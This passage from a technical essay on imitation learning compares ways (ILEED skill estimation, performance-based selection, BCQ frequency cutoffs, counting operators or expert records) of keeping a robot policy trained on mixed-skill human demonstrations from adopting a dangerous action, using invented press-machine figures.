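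They also used the robot-arm recordings of people fitting a square nut over a rod, where Mandlekar and colleagues had graded the operators. These are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Training data | Recurrent cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Adequate pair | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Weakest pair | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Best and weakest pairs | 73.3 | 77.3 |
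| All three pairs | 78.0 | 78.0 |

ILEED was at least as good on every dataset, but the table gives little support for the idea that it worked mainly by identifying novices and discounting their demonstrations. If it had, we would expect it to help most when the data mixed strong and weak operators. It gained 7 or 8 points on each pair of operators alone, 4 on the best and weakest pairs together, and nothing on all six people. With so few training runs, this pattern could be noise.

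### When the trainee looks like the expert

ILEED treats low skill as random error, but a repeated mistake isn't random. How much this matters depends on who wrote the records for a given state. We can fit the model by hand to both invented press examples.

For the stuck part, suppose the experienced operators used the tongs 300 times and compressed air 50 times. The novices used the tongs 100 times, air 30 times, their hands 15 times and the steel bar 5 times. The best fit gives the experienced operators a skill of 1 and the novices about 0.7, and the ideal policy, correctly, never reaches in. The novices' use of their hands and the steel bar is close enough to random to be attributed to chance in the model.

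At the jam, by contrast, the trainee made most of the visits and reached past the guard after half of them. Random choice among three actions can't explain a habit that occurs half the time. The best fit gives the trainee a skill of 1 and the veterans about 0.77, with an ideal policy that reaches past the guard 42 percent of the time. Plain pooling gave 40 percent, so the correction makes the result slightly worse.

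Fitting many states together would help a little. Even if the model had already learned from other states that the veterans' skill is 1 and the trainee's is 0.7, it would still give reaching past the guard a probability of about 35 percent after a jam. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can mistake the ideal policy for a distorted version of it, and that this risk falls with more demonstrators. They also say that a single skill number is too simple for some kinds of error.

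Gao and colleagues argue that staying close to weak demonstrators' actions does the most harm in states that experts also visit, because the weak actions pull the learner away from good ones. Where the two groups visit different states, the weak records have less influence on the learner's actions in the experts' states. Demonstrators are also easiest to compare in shared states, since ILEED has no expert to compare novices with in states that only novices reach.

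### Selecting runs that improve performance

An engineer can also judge a demonstration by whether it improves the trained policy, regardless of who made it. The direct method is to train the policy with and without the demonstration, compare the success rates, and keep the demonstration if it helps. This should remove clumsy demonstrations, including those by experts, but it can also favor a dangerous action that completes the task.

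Suppose we rank the 500 stuck-part records by output and, for simplicity, give each record its action's average: 0.9 for reaching in, 0.7 for the tongs, 0.6 for air and 0.2 for the steel bar. Dropping the lowest fifth removes every record of using the steel bar or air, plus 15 of using the tongs. All 15 records of reaching in remain, and their share rises from 3 to 3.75 percent.

Stricter selection makes this worse. If we keep only the best 50 records, 15 are reaches and 35 are uses of the tongs. Reaching in then makes up 30 percent of the data, and its ratio to the most common action is 0.43. That is above BCQ's cutoff of 0.3, so reaching in is allowed, although it fell below the cutoff in the full log.

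The same selection method removes reaching in first if the success score deducts enough for hazards, so the method itself isn't the problem. But that score needs either the labels discussed above or test runs in which someone counts injuries. Checking in a simulator is safe if the simulator includes the hazard. Checking on a real press under close supervision would bring back the second exception, because the supervisor would prevent the injuries the test is meant to count.

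### Counting people instead of records

A factory could also keep its frequency-based safeguard but change what it counts. None of the experiments described so far tested these rules on human data, so we calculated the comparison below from invented figures.

In this example, seven experienced operators make 50 visits each and ten novices make 15 each. To make the test harder, we add an action that only two of the experienced operators know, setting a safety block under the ram before lifting the part out. This is the safest way to free the part, and it accounts for four of the 300 records we counted as tongs. Reaching in appears twice in the table, once as a habit shared by eight novices and once as a single novice's habit.

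| Action | Records: experienced / novice | People | At least 10 records | At least 3 people | At least 3 records from experienced operators | Ratio to tongs above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongs | 296 / 100 | 17 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Compressed air | 50 / 30 | 12 | permitted | permitted | permitted | rejected |
| Reaching in, shared habit | 0 / 15 | 8 | permitted | permitted | rejected | rejected |
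| Reaching in, one novice | 0 / 15 | 1 | permitted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Steel bar | 0 / 5 | 3 | rejected | permitted | rejected | rejected |
| Safety block | 4 / 0 | 2 | rejected | rejected | permitted | rejected |

Counting people instead of repetitions stops one person's odd habit from passing the check. But it doesn't catch a mistake that novices share, and it rejects the safety block because only two people know it. It also becomes less effective as the factory hires more novices. If one novice in ten has the habit, the chance that at least three novices in the log have it is 7 percent with ten novices and 89 percent with 50.

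The relative threshold rejects reaching in, but it also rejects every other action except using the tongs. Lowering the cutoff doesn't help, because reaching in is almost four times as common as using the safety block, so any minimum pooled frequency that permits the block also permits reaching in. After a jam, where the trainee wrote most of the records, the relative threshold permits the dangerous action.

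Requiring records from experienced operators is the only rule here that gets both right. It relies on what skilled people avoid, so it works even when a supervisor prevents the harm and the log shows no injury. In this case, there are also enough visits to make the avoidance informative. If experienced operators never reached in during 350 visits, their true rate of reaching in is probably below 0.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After only 20 visits, the same record would be compatible with a rate as high as 14 percent.

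The rule assumes that experienced people avoid the dangerous action, but some veterans take shortcuts that a cautious trainee wouldn't dare to. If veterans reach in only when the brake is sound, the rule will use their records to permit the action even for a learner that can't tell a sound brake from a worn one. The rule would also reject a good method that a novice discovered, and it would permit nothing in a state that no expert has visited. The press would then have to stop and call someone, which may be the right response.

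The rule also depends on accurate operator names. Suppose novices do a fifth of their work under a veteran's login, perhaps because the veteran signed in at the start of the shift. On average, three of the 15 reaches would then carry a veteran's name. The chance of at least three, which is enough for the rule to permit reaching in, is about 60 percent.
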